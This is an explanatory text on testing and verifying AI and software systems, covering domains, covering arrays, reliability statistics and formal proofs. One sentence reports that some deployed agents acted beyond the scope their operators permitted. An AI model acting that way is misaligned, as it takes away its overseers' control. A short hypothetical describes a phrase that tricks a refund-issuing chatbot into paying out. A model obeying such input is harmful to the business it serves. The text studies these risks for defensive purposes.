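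Suppose it snows on 5% of trips and is cold on 30%. If the two were independent, 3.5% of the tests would have snow in warm weather and 1.5% would have snow in the cold. The modeller adds the rule that it never snows in warm weather. The algorithm then assigns 5% to cold trips with snow, 25% to cold trips without snow and 70% to warm trips without snow. The totals for snow and cold haven't changed, but the tests now include more than three times as many snowy scenes that could happen.

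For looser relationships, the modeller draws a curve, such as one showing the usual temperature at each time of day. Many joint distributions fit the given frequencies, and the algorithm chooses the one whose temperatures are closest to the curve on average. The modeller can add noise if the real relationship is weaker than the one in that distribution.

Weather records can show how often each condition occurs, but how often conditions occur together is partly guesswork, and the measured reliability can depend heavily on these combinations. Suppose it rains on 10% of trips and 40% of trips are at night. Rainy nights could then make up anything from 0 to 10% of trips. If a detector fails on 1% of rainy nights and 0.01% of other trips, its overall failure rate is between 0.01% and 0.11%. In Wiesbrock's railway model, cars don't slow down as they approach a level crossing. Wiesbrock acknowledges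 that such simplifications are coarse, and this one affects the encounters that a train's obstacle detector is meant to handle.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each, but concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources.

### Assessing a general model one application at a time

A general-purpose language model can write a poem, summarise a contract or answer a medical question, so no short list of physical conditions, such as roads and weather, describes its domain. Khlaaf proposes five categories instead. The table shows how she applies them to a network that detects skin cancer in photographs.

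| Category | What it records | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people involved, including those who supplied or labelled data | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system that the hazard comes from | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits, such as age or religion, that put people at risk of worse treatment | Race |
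| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data |

The hazard in this example is that the training data don't properly represent all skin tones, so the network may miss cancer in patients who aren't white.

An assessor chooses one application and works through the combinations of the other four categories, looking for hazards. The assessor rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, proposes safeguards, and rates it again once the safeguards are in place. Khlaaf's main entries include 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 6,384 combinations for one application. Her 17 applications would raise the total to 108,528.

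Even a complete table shows only that someone has thought about each combination, not that anyone has tested it. The categories are also too broad to set limits. "Human health" includes both booking an appointment and choosing a drug dose, so whoever deploys the model still has to specify which of these it may do. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. Her list of protected characteristics does help with a weakness of representative tests, which is that an acceptable average can hide a high failure rate in one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally large, it roughly meets the target on average but misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the target allows. Testers therefore have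 to check each group separately.

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application because the same weakness can have different causes and consequences in each. For example, an invented quotation may spoil a school essay, but in a legal document it may lose a case. She considers assessing a general model without a stated domain intractable because the model has too many applications and therefore too many risks. She also rejects methods developed for random hardware failures.

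### Permissions as part of an agent's domain

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a payment system or a robot's motors. Its domain has to limit what it may do as well as the conditions it may work in. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, adapt the idea of a contract to agents. They use three layers of checks:

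- The user layer compares the agent's plan with the request and with the rules, before the agent observes its surroundings.
- The operational layer checks whether the current situation is inside the domain.
- The functional layer supervises each action as it happens.

What each layer guarantees is what the next layer assumes.

Their domain has five dimensions: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, the context (such as time of day and access restrictions), governance (who has authorised what) and social rules such as privacy. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. The operational layer cancels the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there, and limits the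 robot's speed in a dim corridor.

These contracts hold only with some probability, unlike the contract for the shop's refund routine. If the user layer is right 99% of the time, the operational layer 98% of the time when the user layer was right, and the functional layer 99% of the time when both were, the system is safe about 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 96% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities reliably for agents. The same instruction may lead to different plans, and each step depends on the ones before it, so the usual statistical methods don't apply. They argue that agents need at least three layers because of when information becomes available, and the care robot example illustrates this claim but doesn't test it.

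### A customer-service model that can give refunds

Suppose the online shop replaces its web form with a language model that chats with customers and can issue refunds. The table lists the parameters of the model's domain.

| Parameter | What the shop permits | Can testers count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up an order, issue a refund, transfer the chat to an employee | Yes, three tools |
| Data | Orders of the customer who has logged in | Yes, own orders or someone else's |
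| Authority | Refunds of up to €50 alone, or up to €500 with an employee's approval | Yes, in cents |
| Age of the order | 0 to 30 days since delivery | Yes, 31 values |
| Refunds per chat | One | Yes |
| Language | English or German | Mostly, although some customers mix them |
| Customer's claim | Must be true | Yes, two values, but the chat doesn't show which is right |
| Topic | Orders, deliveries and returns | No agreed bins |
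| Wording | Anything | No agreed bins |
| Earlier messages | Up to 50 | Their number, but not their content |

The first five parameters are as easy to test as the web form if the shop puts the limits in the refund tool. The tool then refuses to pay €50.01 without approval, whatever the customer writes, and testers can check this without involving the model. If the limit appears only in the model's instructions, a customer may be able to persuade the model to ignore it, so testers would have to test it with differently worded requests.

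The number of possible wordings is finite but far too large for tests to cover. If each word in a 20-word message could be any of five plausible alternatives, the message would have 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

Topics are fewer, but people divide chats into topics differently. A customer might write, "My father died before his parcel came. Can you refund the money to my account?" This could count as a late delivery, a bereavement, a change of bank details or an attempted fraud. Suppose one tester divides the shop's chats into 10 topics and another divides them into 40. The same 200 test chats might reach all 10 of the first tester's topics but only 22 of the second's. Without either tester making a mistake, coverage would be 100% under the first division and 55% under the second.

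The shop could use a second model to sort chats into topics. That would make the count repeatable, but someone would have to verify the second model too. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural networks from their method because a network that detects the edge of a domain would also need a domain of its own. A simpler check is to have two employees sort the same chats independently. If they often disagree, coverage by topic is of little use as a measure.

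Testers cannot assume that a test of one message covers similarly worded messages. Removing "not" from "I did not receive the parcel" reverses the claim, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning unchanged. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually as an agent moves away from its assumptions. This requires measuring the distance between two meanings, and they point out that no suitable measure exists yet.

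For topic and wording, the shop can instead test a random sample of real chats, as in an operational profile. The sample will include common topics even if nobody has named them. It will miss most rare ones, and chats from before the change won't include tricks that customers invent once they know a model decides on refunds.

The shop can also limit the damage from chats that nobody tested. With 1,000 chats a day and one refund of up to €50 in each, the shop can lose at most €50,000 a day to refunds the model issues by itself, and a daily cap in the refund tool could reduce this to €2,000. The cap doesn't control what the model writes, so the model may still offer a refund that the tool won't pay. The cap also protects the shop only if the model has no other way to move money, and some deployed agents have acted outside the scope their operators permitted.

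### The objection that a narrow domain wastes a general model

Companies buy general models partly because customers ask for things that nobody listed in advance. If the shop's model transfers every chat that isn't about orders, deliveries or returns, the shop may feel that a web form could have done the same job for less money.

Khlaaf answers by comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it is unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. A narrow domain also restricts only one use of the model. The shop could use the same model to draft advertisements under a second domain, just as a car can have one domain for motorways and another for parking.

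Aviation authorities also certify engines separately from aircraft, and manufacturers then fit the same engine to several types of aircraft. Developers of general models could similarly test some properties once for all customers, such as how reliably a model follows instructions about its tools. But other test results may not carry over from one use to another. An engine maker can list the temperatures, pressures and loads that matter in any aircraft, whereas a model's record of handling refunds well is weak evidence that it will give good medical advice.

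Khlaaf's answer works less well for a public chatbot, which people use for whatever they like. The developer can assess the main applications one by one, but will have no evidence that its tests cover the rest.

The shop has an easier option because its employees can take over a chat. It can start with three topics, record what customers ask about in the chats that the model transfers, and add each new topic after testing the model on it. Kaakai and colleagues recommend much the same approach for outliers in aviation. The shop can use the share of chats that still go to an employee to judge how much the narrow domain limits the model's usefulness.

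## How many tests a claim of coverage needs

Before the shop lets its model handle a new topic, it has to decide how many test chats are enough, which depends on what it wants to claim. The shop can find the number by counting if it wants to claim that the tests included every combination of certain conditions, but it needs statistics to claim that the model fails in fewer than one chat in 1,000.

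### Nine tests for the bus

A domain with ten parameters of five values each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations but only 1,125 value pairs, because ten parameters form 45 pairs and each pair can take 25 combinations of values. Every test sets all ten parameters and therefore covers 45 value pairs. Covering all 1,125 would take 25 tests if no value pair occurred twice, but some repetition is unavoidable. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 29 as the smallest possible number of tests for seven parameters of five values, so ten parameters need at least 29.

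A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that includes every combination of values of any t parameters. The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of those combinations that it includes.

The driverless bus's domain has 60 permitted combinations, which contain 56 different value pairs. Nine tests cover them all:

| Test | Nearest road user | Speed (km/h) | Rainfall | Road | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
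| 1 | Pedestrian | 0–20 | Light rain | Minor | Day |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 20–40 | Dry | Distributor | Day |
| 3 | Pedestrian | 40–70 | Dry | Minor | Night |
| 4 | Cyclist | 0–20 | Dry | Distributor | Night |
| 5 | Cyclist | 20–40 | Light rain | Minor | Night |
| 6 | Cyclist | 40–70 | Dry | Distributor | Day |
| 7 | Car | 0–20 | Light rain | Minor | Day |
| 8 | Car | 20–40 | Light rain | Distributor | Night |
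| 9 | Car | 40–70 | Dry | Distributor | Day |

Covering every value pair takes at least nine tests, because three kinds of road user and three speed ranges make nine pairs, and each test can contain only one of these nine. The three tests that reached all twelve of the bus's bins cover 27 of the 56 value pairs, or 48%.

The nine tests include a pedestrian in rain, a pedestrian at night and a rainy night, but no pedestrian on a rainy night. A bus that fails only when all three conditions occur together would pass all nine. Covering every combination of three parameters would take at least 18 tests.

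*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the general rule that the size of a t-way covering array for n parameters with v values each grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. The table applies the counting to ten parameters with five values each. Its last column is vᵗ, the number of tests needed if no t-way combination occurred twice.

| Parameters combined (t) | Combinations of values | Tests without any repetition |
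|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Real arrays are larger than the ideal. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that a tester may need two to three times the ideal number of tests.

Extra parameters add relatively few tests because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists arrays that cover all four-way combinations of values for parameters with six values each. Ten parameters need 3,713 tests and 20 need 6,015, although the number of full combinations rises from 60 million to almost 4 quadrillion. Finer bins add many more tests. Doubling the number of bins per parameter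 from five to ten multiplies the ideal number of four-way tests by 16.

Random tests also cover most combinations, but covering the last few takes many more tests. For ten parameters with four values each, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that 151 chosen tests cover every three-way combination, while random generation needs more than 900.

### How many conditions cause a failure

If every fault in a program needs at most t conditions to trigger it, an array of strength t will trigger them all. For example, a fault that causes a failure only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300 needs two conditions. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers examined failure records to find out how large t has to be. The table, from Kuhn and colleagues, shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

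| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

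Testing pairs would therefore have exposed nearly all the failures in medical devices but only about half of those in the collision-avoidance program. Researchers had planted the errors in that program, while those in the other five systems occurred naturally.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", with the caveat "within reason". The percentages behind this claim are based on limited records. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the NASA figures come from 329 error reports from a single system that was still in development.

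The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed and described. A failure that needs eight conditions would occur rarely and be hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to reach a bug database. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, note that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six variables, but this does not show that none exists. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, observes that software with more testing or more users has fewer failures with a single cause. The faults that remain in a mature product may therefore need higher-strength arrays to detect than its early faults did.

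Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo attached two conditions to their result: the variables have few distinct values, and the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The bus's fault at exactly 20 m violates the first condition, because no choice of bins guarantees a test at that value. The double refund in the shop's web form violates the second, because it depends on the order in which two requests read and write the same record.

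### Trained networks and the six-condition limit

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* extends the finding to driverless cars and suggests that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. The failure records it relies on came from conventional software. In his 2023 slides, Kuhn lists "Is this also true of autonomous systems?" as an open research question.

Even counting the conditions that trigger a failure is harder for a machine-learning component than for ordinary code. NIST attributes a fatal crash to four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn's slides list two factors for what appears to be the same crash, the white truck and the bright sky. A programmer can identify the conditions that trigger a bug from the conditional statements in ordinary code, but not from a neural network's weights.

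Gladisch and co-authors (2020), whose work on vision datasets NIST summarises, came closest to applying covering arrays to a network's image inputs. They described the domain by its environmental features and generated test sets that guarantee coverage of the features and their interactions. They also used the method to identify images missing from a dataset, and tried it on an internal project and two public datasets. The method makes an image dataset's coverage measurable, but it doesn't establish how many features combine when a network fails.

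Klück and colleagues (2023), also cited in NIST's summary, compared test methods on automated driving systems. Three-way arrays found every listed type of fault, while random tests and tests guided by a search algorithm did not always do so. This fits the finding for conventional software, but the study tested whole driving systems, and a list of fault types is easier to complete than a list of pictures that confuse a detector.

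An example in Kuhn's slides suggests that pairs matter for training data too. Developers trained networks to detect aircraft in satellite pictures of California, described by 12 features with three bins each. A network trained on 21,151 pictures of the south did worse on the north, while one trained on 10,849 pictures of the north did as well on the south as on the north. The southern pictures lacked 12% of the pairs of feature values found in the north, and the northern pictures lacked 2% of those found in the south. The example compares only one pair of datasets, and NIST (2021) introduced measures of this kind as research tools whose value for assurance is still to be determined.

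The six-condition limit does not hold for individual pixel values. In the toy network with 150,528 inputs, changing one number from one extreme to the other moves the score by at most 0.01, so reducing a score of 3 to zero requires changing at least 300 numbers at once. An array that covers every six-way combination of pixel values is not guaranteed to include such a change. If the limit holds for networks at all, it can hold only for the conditions people use to describe a scene, such as rain or darkness.

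### Three divided by n

The nine passing tests on the bus can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the tester chose them to cover pairs of parameter values. To estimate one, the tester has to draw trials at random from the operational profile.

Let p be the probability that the system fails on one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester now asks how large p can be before a clean run becomes less than 5% likely:

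- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 chats without a failure, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that its model fails in fewer than one chat in 1,000. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a run of 3,000 chats with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. If one chat fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 4.7/n, where n is the number of chats, and if two fail, it rises to 6.3/n.

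The size of the domain doesn't appear in the formula. The shop needs the same 3,000 chats whether its customers have ten ways of asking for a refund or ten trillion. But the result is an average over the profile, so it can hide a condition in which the model always fails if that condition is rare enough.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3,000 in five minutes, but they all show the same street in the same light. And the test oracle has to detect the failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

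### The price of very low rates

The system in Wiesbrock's example, which may miss at most one person in 100 million, would need 300 million encounters without a miss. Aircraft software has to meet stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets the requirement would take three times as long.

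Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the wait. The first is to fix bugs as testing finds them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. A flight computer that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

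The other way is to have two teams write the program separately and use both versions. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume this independence, since the teams may make the same mistakes, and that confirming it at such low rates takes as much testing as before.

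They allow one exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same claim needs only 16 days of testing. This doesn't help with flight control or driving, where inputs arrive many times a second.

Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it with the test results. If every rate is equally plausible at first, the chance of m more hours without a failure after n failure-free hours is n/(n + m). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

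Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to driverless cars in 2016. In 2013, traffic accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. This would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times better. To show a rate of one death in 10 billion miles, the same 100 cars would need about 1,400 years.

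Bloomfield and Rushby sort claims into four rough levels. The table adds the testing that each would require if testers had no other evidence.

| Level of assurance | Failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Modest | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 months |
| Strong | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342 years |
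| Exceptional | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 342,000 years |

They place fatal accidents in aircraft and cars at the strong level, and conclude that testing alone cannot assure critical systems. They warn that even at the weak level, where testing alone might seem feasible, it is hard to get the profile, the sampling and the oracle right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more favourable about weak-level cases. He argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

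### What prior confidence adds

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Their engineers also examine how the software was designed and built, which gives them a reason to believe that it has few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this belief with test results. The engineer states a probability that the program has no faults, and the method spreads the remaining probability over possible failure rates in the way that gives the least favourable result.

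Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident that the program is free of faults. After n clean hours, they can expect another 10n. The arithmetic is short. Let s be the chance that a faulty program survives the n test hours, so that its chance of surviving the next 10n hours is s¹⁰. After a clean test, the risk of a failure in those 10n hours is

0.05 × s × (1 − s¹⁰) / (0.95 + 0.05 × s).

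The risk is highest, at 3.6%, when s is about 0.79. It is small when s is close to 0, because the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and when s is close to 1, because the fault will probably not show in the next 10n hours either. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives a risk of 91%.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the prior belief. Engineers who are 95% sure that a program has no faults put the risk at no more than 5% before running any tests. If they are only 50% sure, the worst-case risk after the same clean test is 40%. The argument is therefore only as strong as the reasons for being 95% sure, and a single failure would invalidate it by showing that the program has a fault.

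Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by making the claim in stages, which they call bootstrapping. If the first year of service amounts to 100,000 hours across all copies, engineers need 10,000 failure-free test hours before that year starts. If the first year is also failure-free, it supports a claim about a longer period with more copies, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, objects to bootstrapping that relies on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where engineers have justified prior confidence. They concede his point that the first users bear more risk than later ones.

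A neural network rarely qualifies. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding of its internal workings infeasible at present. Developers also usually cannot be 95% sure that their network is faultless, because they have seen it make mistakes on the test data, such as missing pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want to place as little trust as possible in the network and to surround it with simpler guards, much like the guardian that Razdan and colleagues propose. A guard that has to perceive the road may also depend on machine learning, in which case it has the same problem.

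### When a clean record stops counting

Both the 3/n rule and the Bayesian argument assume that future trips will resemble the tests. Suppose the bus completes 3,000 random trips without a failure, three of them on rainy nights. Its operator can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. The operator then moves the unmodified bus to another route in the same domain, where 10% of trips are on rainy nights. Three trips without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% in those conditions, so failures on rainy nights alone could now affect up to 6.3% of all trips.

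An update has a similar effect because, strictly, a new version starts with no failure-free hours. Few developers could wait 12.5 years between updates. Engineers may be able to keep part of the old evidence for hand-written code if they can show that a change leaves most of the program untouched. For a retrained network, they would need some other reason to believe the new version is at least as good.

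Frequent retesting also weakens the confidence level. A version whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If developers test up to 14 such versions and release the first that passes, the chance that they release one is just over 50%.

The statistical argument breaks down most seriously when people deliberately choose inputs that make the system fail. A failure rate is the total probability, under the profile, of all the inputs that cause failures. Suppose one chat in a million contains a phrase that makes the shop's model issue a refund it shouldn't. The 3,000 test chats would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary customers, with 1,000 chats a day, would use it about once in three years. The claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 chats is correct. But a customer who discovers the phrase can tell others and use it in every chat, and all of those chats will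 fail.

More random testing doesn't solve this, because random noise almost never produces the change that an attacker would choose for the toy network's picture. A random change would have to be about 200 times the typical size to erase a score of 3, so testers could run noisy pictures for centuries without seeing a failure. Covering arrays also leave gaps. The nine tests for the bus omit 51 of its 60 permitted combinations.

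The shop could hire people to attack its model and count their attempts. If 3,000 attempts fail, the 3/n rule limits the success rate of further attempts by people with the same skills and knowledge. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has a better method or can practise on a copy of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby list security exposure among the changes that an argument from past experience has to address. Kuhn calls security a much bigger problem than safety assurance and asks whether it is solvable.

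The shop's daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever an attacker writes, because the cap doesn't depend on how likely each message is. Similarly, a mathematical proof that the system behaves correctly on every input in a region holds within that region however likely each input is.

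## Proof over a whole region in place of tests at points

A proof can cover every input in a region, even infinitely many, because it relies only on what those inputs have in common. In the online shop's refund routine, let P be the price the customer paid, R the total of earlier refunds and a the amount requested. The routine requires that R ≤ P and a ≤ P − R, and then adds a to R. The new total is R + a ≤ R + (P − R) = P, so the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. The new total also meets the requirement R ≤ P for the next refund, so the argument holds for any number of refunds. A single €500 order had 1.55 million possible inputs, but this proof covers orders of any price.

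Engineers call this approach formal verification. It requires a mathematical description of the region, the component and the property to be proved. For neural networks, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether Ψ(N(x)) is true for every input x that satisfies Φ(x), where Φ describes the region, N is the network and Ψ is the property. A program that attempts this, called a verifier, may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property) or run out of time.

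If the description of a system is wrong, a proof based on it may not apply to the real system. The refund proof describes a routine that handles one request at a time, so the shop can still pay twice when two requests arrive at the same moment.

### Proofs about programs

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach. Suppose each of two refund requests reads the order's record and then changes it. These four steps can happen in six sequences. In four of them, both requests read the record before either changes it, which causes the double refund. The model checker finds one of these sequences and reports it to the programmer. Ten simultaneous requests have about 2.4 quadrillion possible sequences. Model checkers save work by merging sequences that lead to the same state, but the number of states can also grow exponentially.

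In theorem proving, people write a general argument and a computer checks each step. This avoids the enumeration but takes much more human work. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system) that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. The driverless bus could use such a kernel to prevent its entertainment system from accessing the brakes.

The developers of seL4 proved that its C code, originally about 8,700 lines, always follows a mathematical specification. The proof also rules out whole classes of common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof leaves outside:

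- about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors, which the developers assume are correct
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel
- the hardware, which has to work as the model describes
- devices that can write directly to memory, which must not overwrite the kernel
- leaks of secret information through timing

If the bus's entertainment system has a network card that writes directly to memory, a mistake in the card's driver could break the kernel's guarantees, so someone has to verify the driver too. The developers argue that a short list of assumptions is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. They concede that no proof can rule out a cosmic ray changing the memory.

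### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose the bus has a small network that determines whether it brakes. The inputs are the bus's speed x and its closeness y to an obstacle, both scaled from 0 to 1 over a region in which the bus must always brake. The network has two ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

- Unit 1 = ReLU(x + y)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(x − y)
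- Score = 0.3 + unit 1 − unit 2

The bus brakes if the score is above zero. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it might take:

1. x + y is between 0 and 2, so unit 1 outputs between 0 and 2.
2. x − y is between −1 and 1, so unit 2 outputs between 0 and 1.
3. The score is between 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7 and 0.3 + 2 − 0 = 2.3.

The lower bound is negative, so the calculation doesn't prove that the bus always brakes, even though the score never falls below 0.3. Unit 1 outputs 0 only when x and y are both 0, while unit 2 outputs 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0. The calculation combines these two extremes because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x and y.

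Splitting the region into smaller squares reduces this error:

| Side of each square | Number of squares | Lowest bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.05 |

For example, if x is between 0.75 and 1 and y is between 0 and 0.25, unit 1 outputs at least 0.75 and unit 2 at most 1, so the score is at least 0.05. The 16 calculations together prove that the bus brakes everywhere in the region. A verifier can use fewer calculations if it starts with four squares. The two in which y is at least 0.5 already have a lower bound of 0.8, so it only needs to split the other two.

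The computation needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input into four intervals produces 16 boxes for two inputs, about a million for ten, and a number with 1,850 digits for the 3,072 inputs of a tiny colour picture.

A verifier can also split the region by whether a ReLU's input is negative. If x is at least y, unit 2 outputs x − y and the score is 0.3 + 2y. If x is less than y, unit 2 outputs zero and the score is 0.3 + x + y. Both scores are at least 0.3, so checking these two cases gives the exact minimum. But n ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative can produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time.

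Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When x − y is between −1 and 1, unit 2 never outputs more than (x − y + 1)/2. The score is therefore at least x/2 + 3y/2 − 0.2, which is at least −0.2. This one calculation gives as good a bound as splitting into four squares, because it expresses the limit on unit 2 in terms of x and y.

These bounds cover the inputs an attacker would choose, which random testing can miss. If every number in the toy network's picture may change by one brightness step, the score of 3 becomes a range from −2.9 to 8.9, and the attacker's picture scores −2.9. The bounds are exact because each number enters the sum only once.

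### Aircraft that avoid collisions

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 ReLUs, built as prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells the remote pilots of drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The original system used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a problem because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Engineers trained 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible instructions.

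Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and they proved it for all 42 networks it applied to. They proved another property, about a distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours, but ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table.

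Katz and colleagues' program often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds determined the rest. Larger regions still took much longer. Proving that one network's advice stayed the same around a particular input took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01, but 4 hours when it could change by 0.1. The program also used rounded arithmetic, so they couldn't completely rule out an error in the proofs.

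These properties concern the advice at a single moment, and a sensible turn now may still lead to a collision later. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore included the aircraft's movements. They built two systems inspired by ACAS: VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which tells them to turn. Their method has four steps:

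1. Divide the possible situations into small cells (653,600 for VerticalCAS).
2. Use a verifier to find every instruction the networks might give in each cell.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until they include a near collision or stop changing.

Suppose one aircraft is climbing at 10 to 12 ft/s and another is flying level 200 to 210 ft above it. The network advises the climbing aircraft to descend, and its pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². During the next second the lower aircraft still rises by 3.9 to 5.9 ft, so the gap shrinks to between 194.1 and 206.1 ft. The method marks every cell that includes part of this range.

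If the marked cells stop changing and none contains a near collision, the aircraft stay safe indefinitely, for the same reason that the refund proof holds for any number of refunds. Julian and Kochenderfer defined a near collision as separation of less than 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. They proved that VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 390 ft apart vertically when they first come close horizontally. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the pilot follows instructions promptly. When the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², the guaranteed separation fell to 101 ft, and at 6 ft/s² the proof failed.

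A proof can fail even if the aircraft wouldn't collide, because the marked cells include situations that can't occur. But a failed proof can also expose a real weakness. When pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, the networks kept switching between "climb" and "descend". A rule against repeated reversals fixed this, and the proof then succeeded. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

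Fixed limits on a pilot's behaviour are a strong assumption. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead uses a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move, so its guarantees are also probabilistic.

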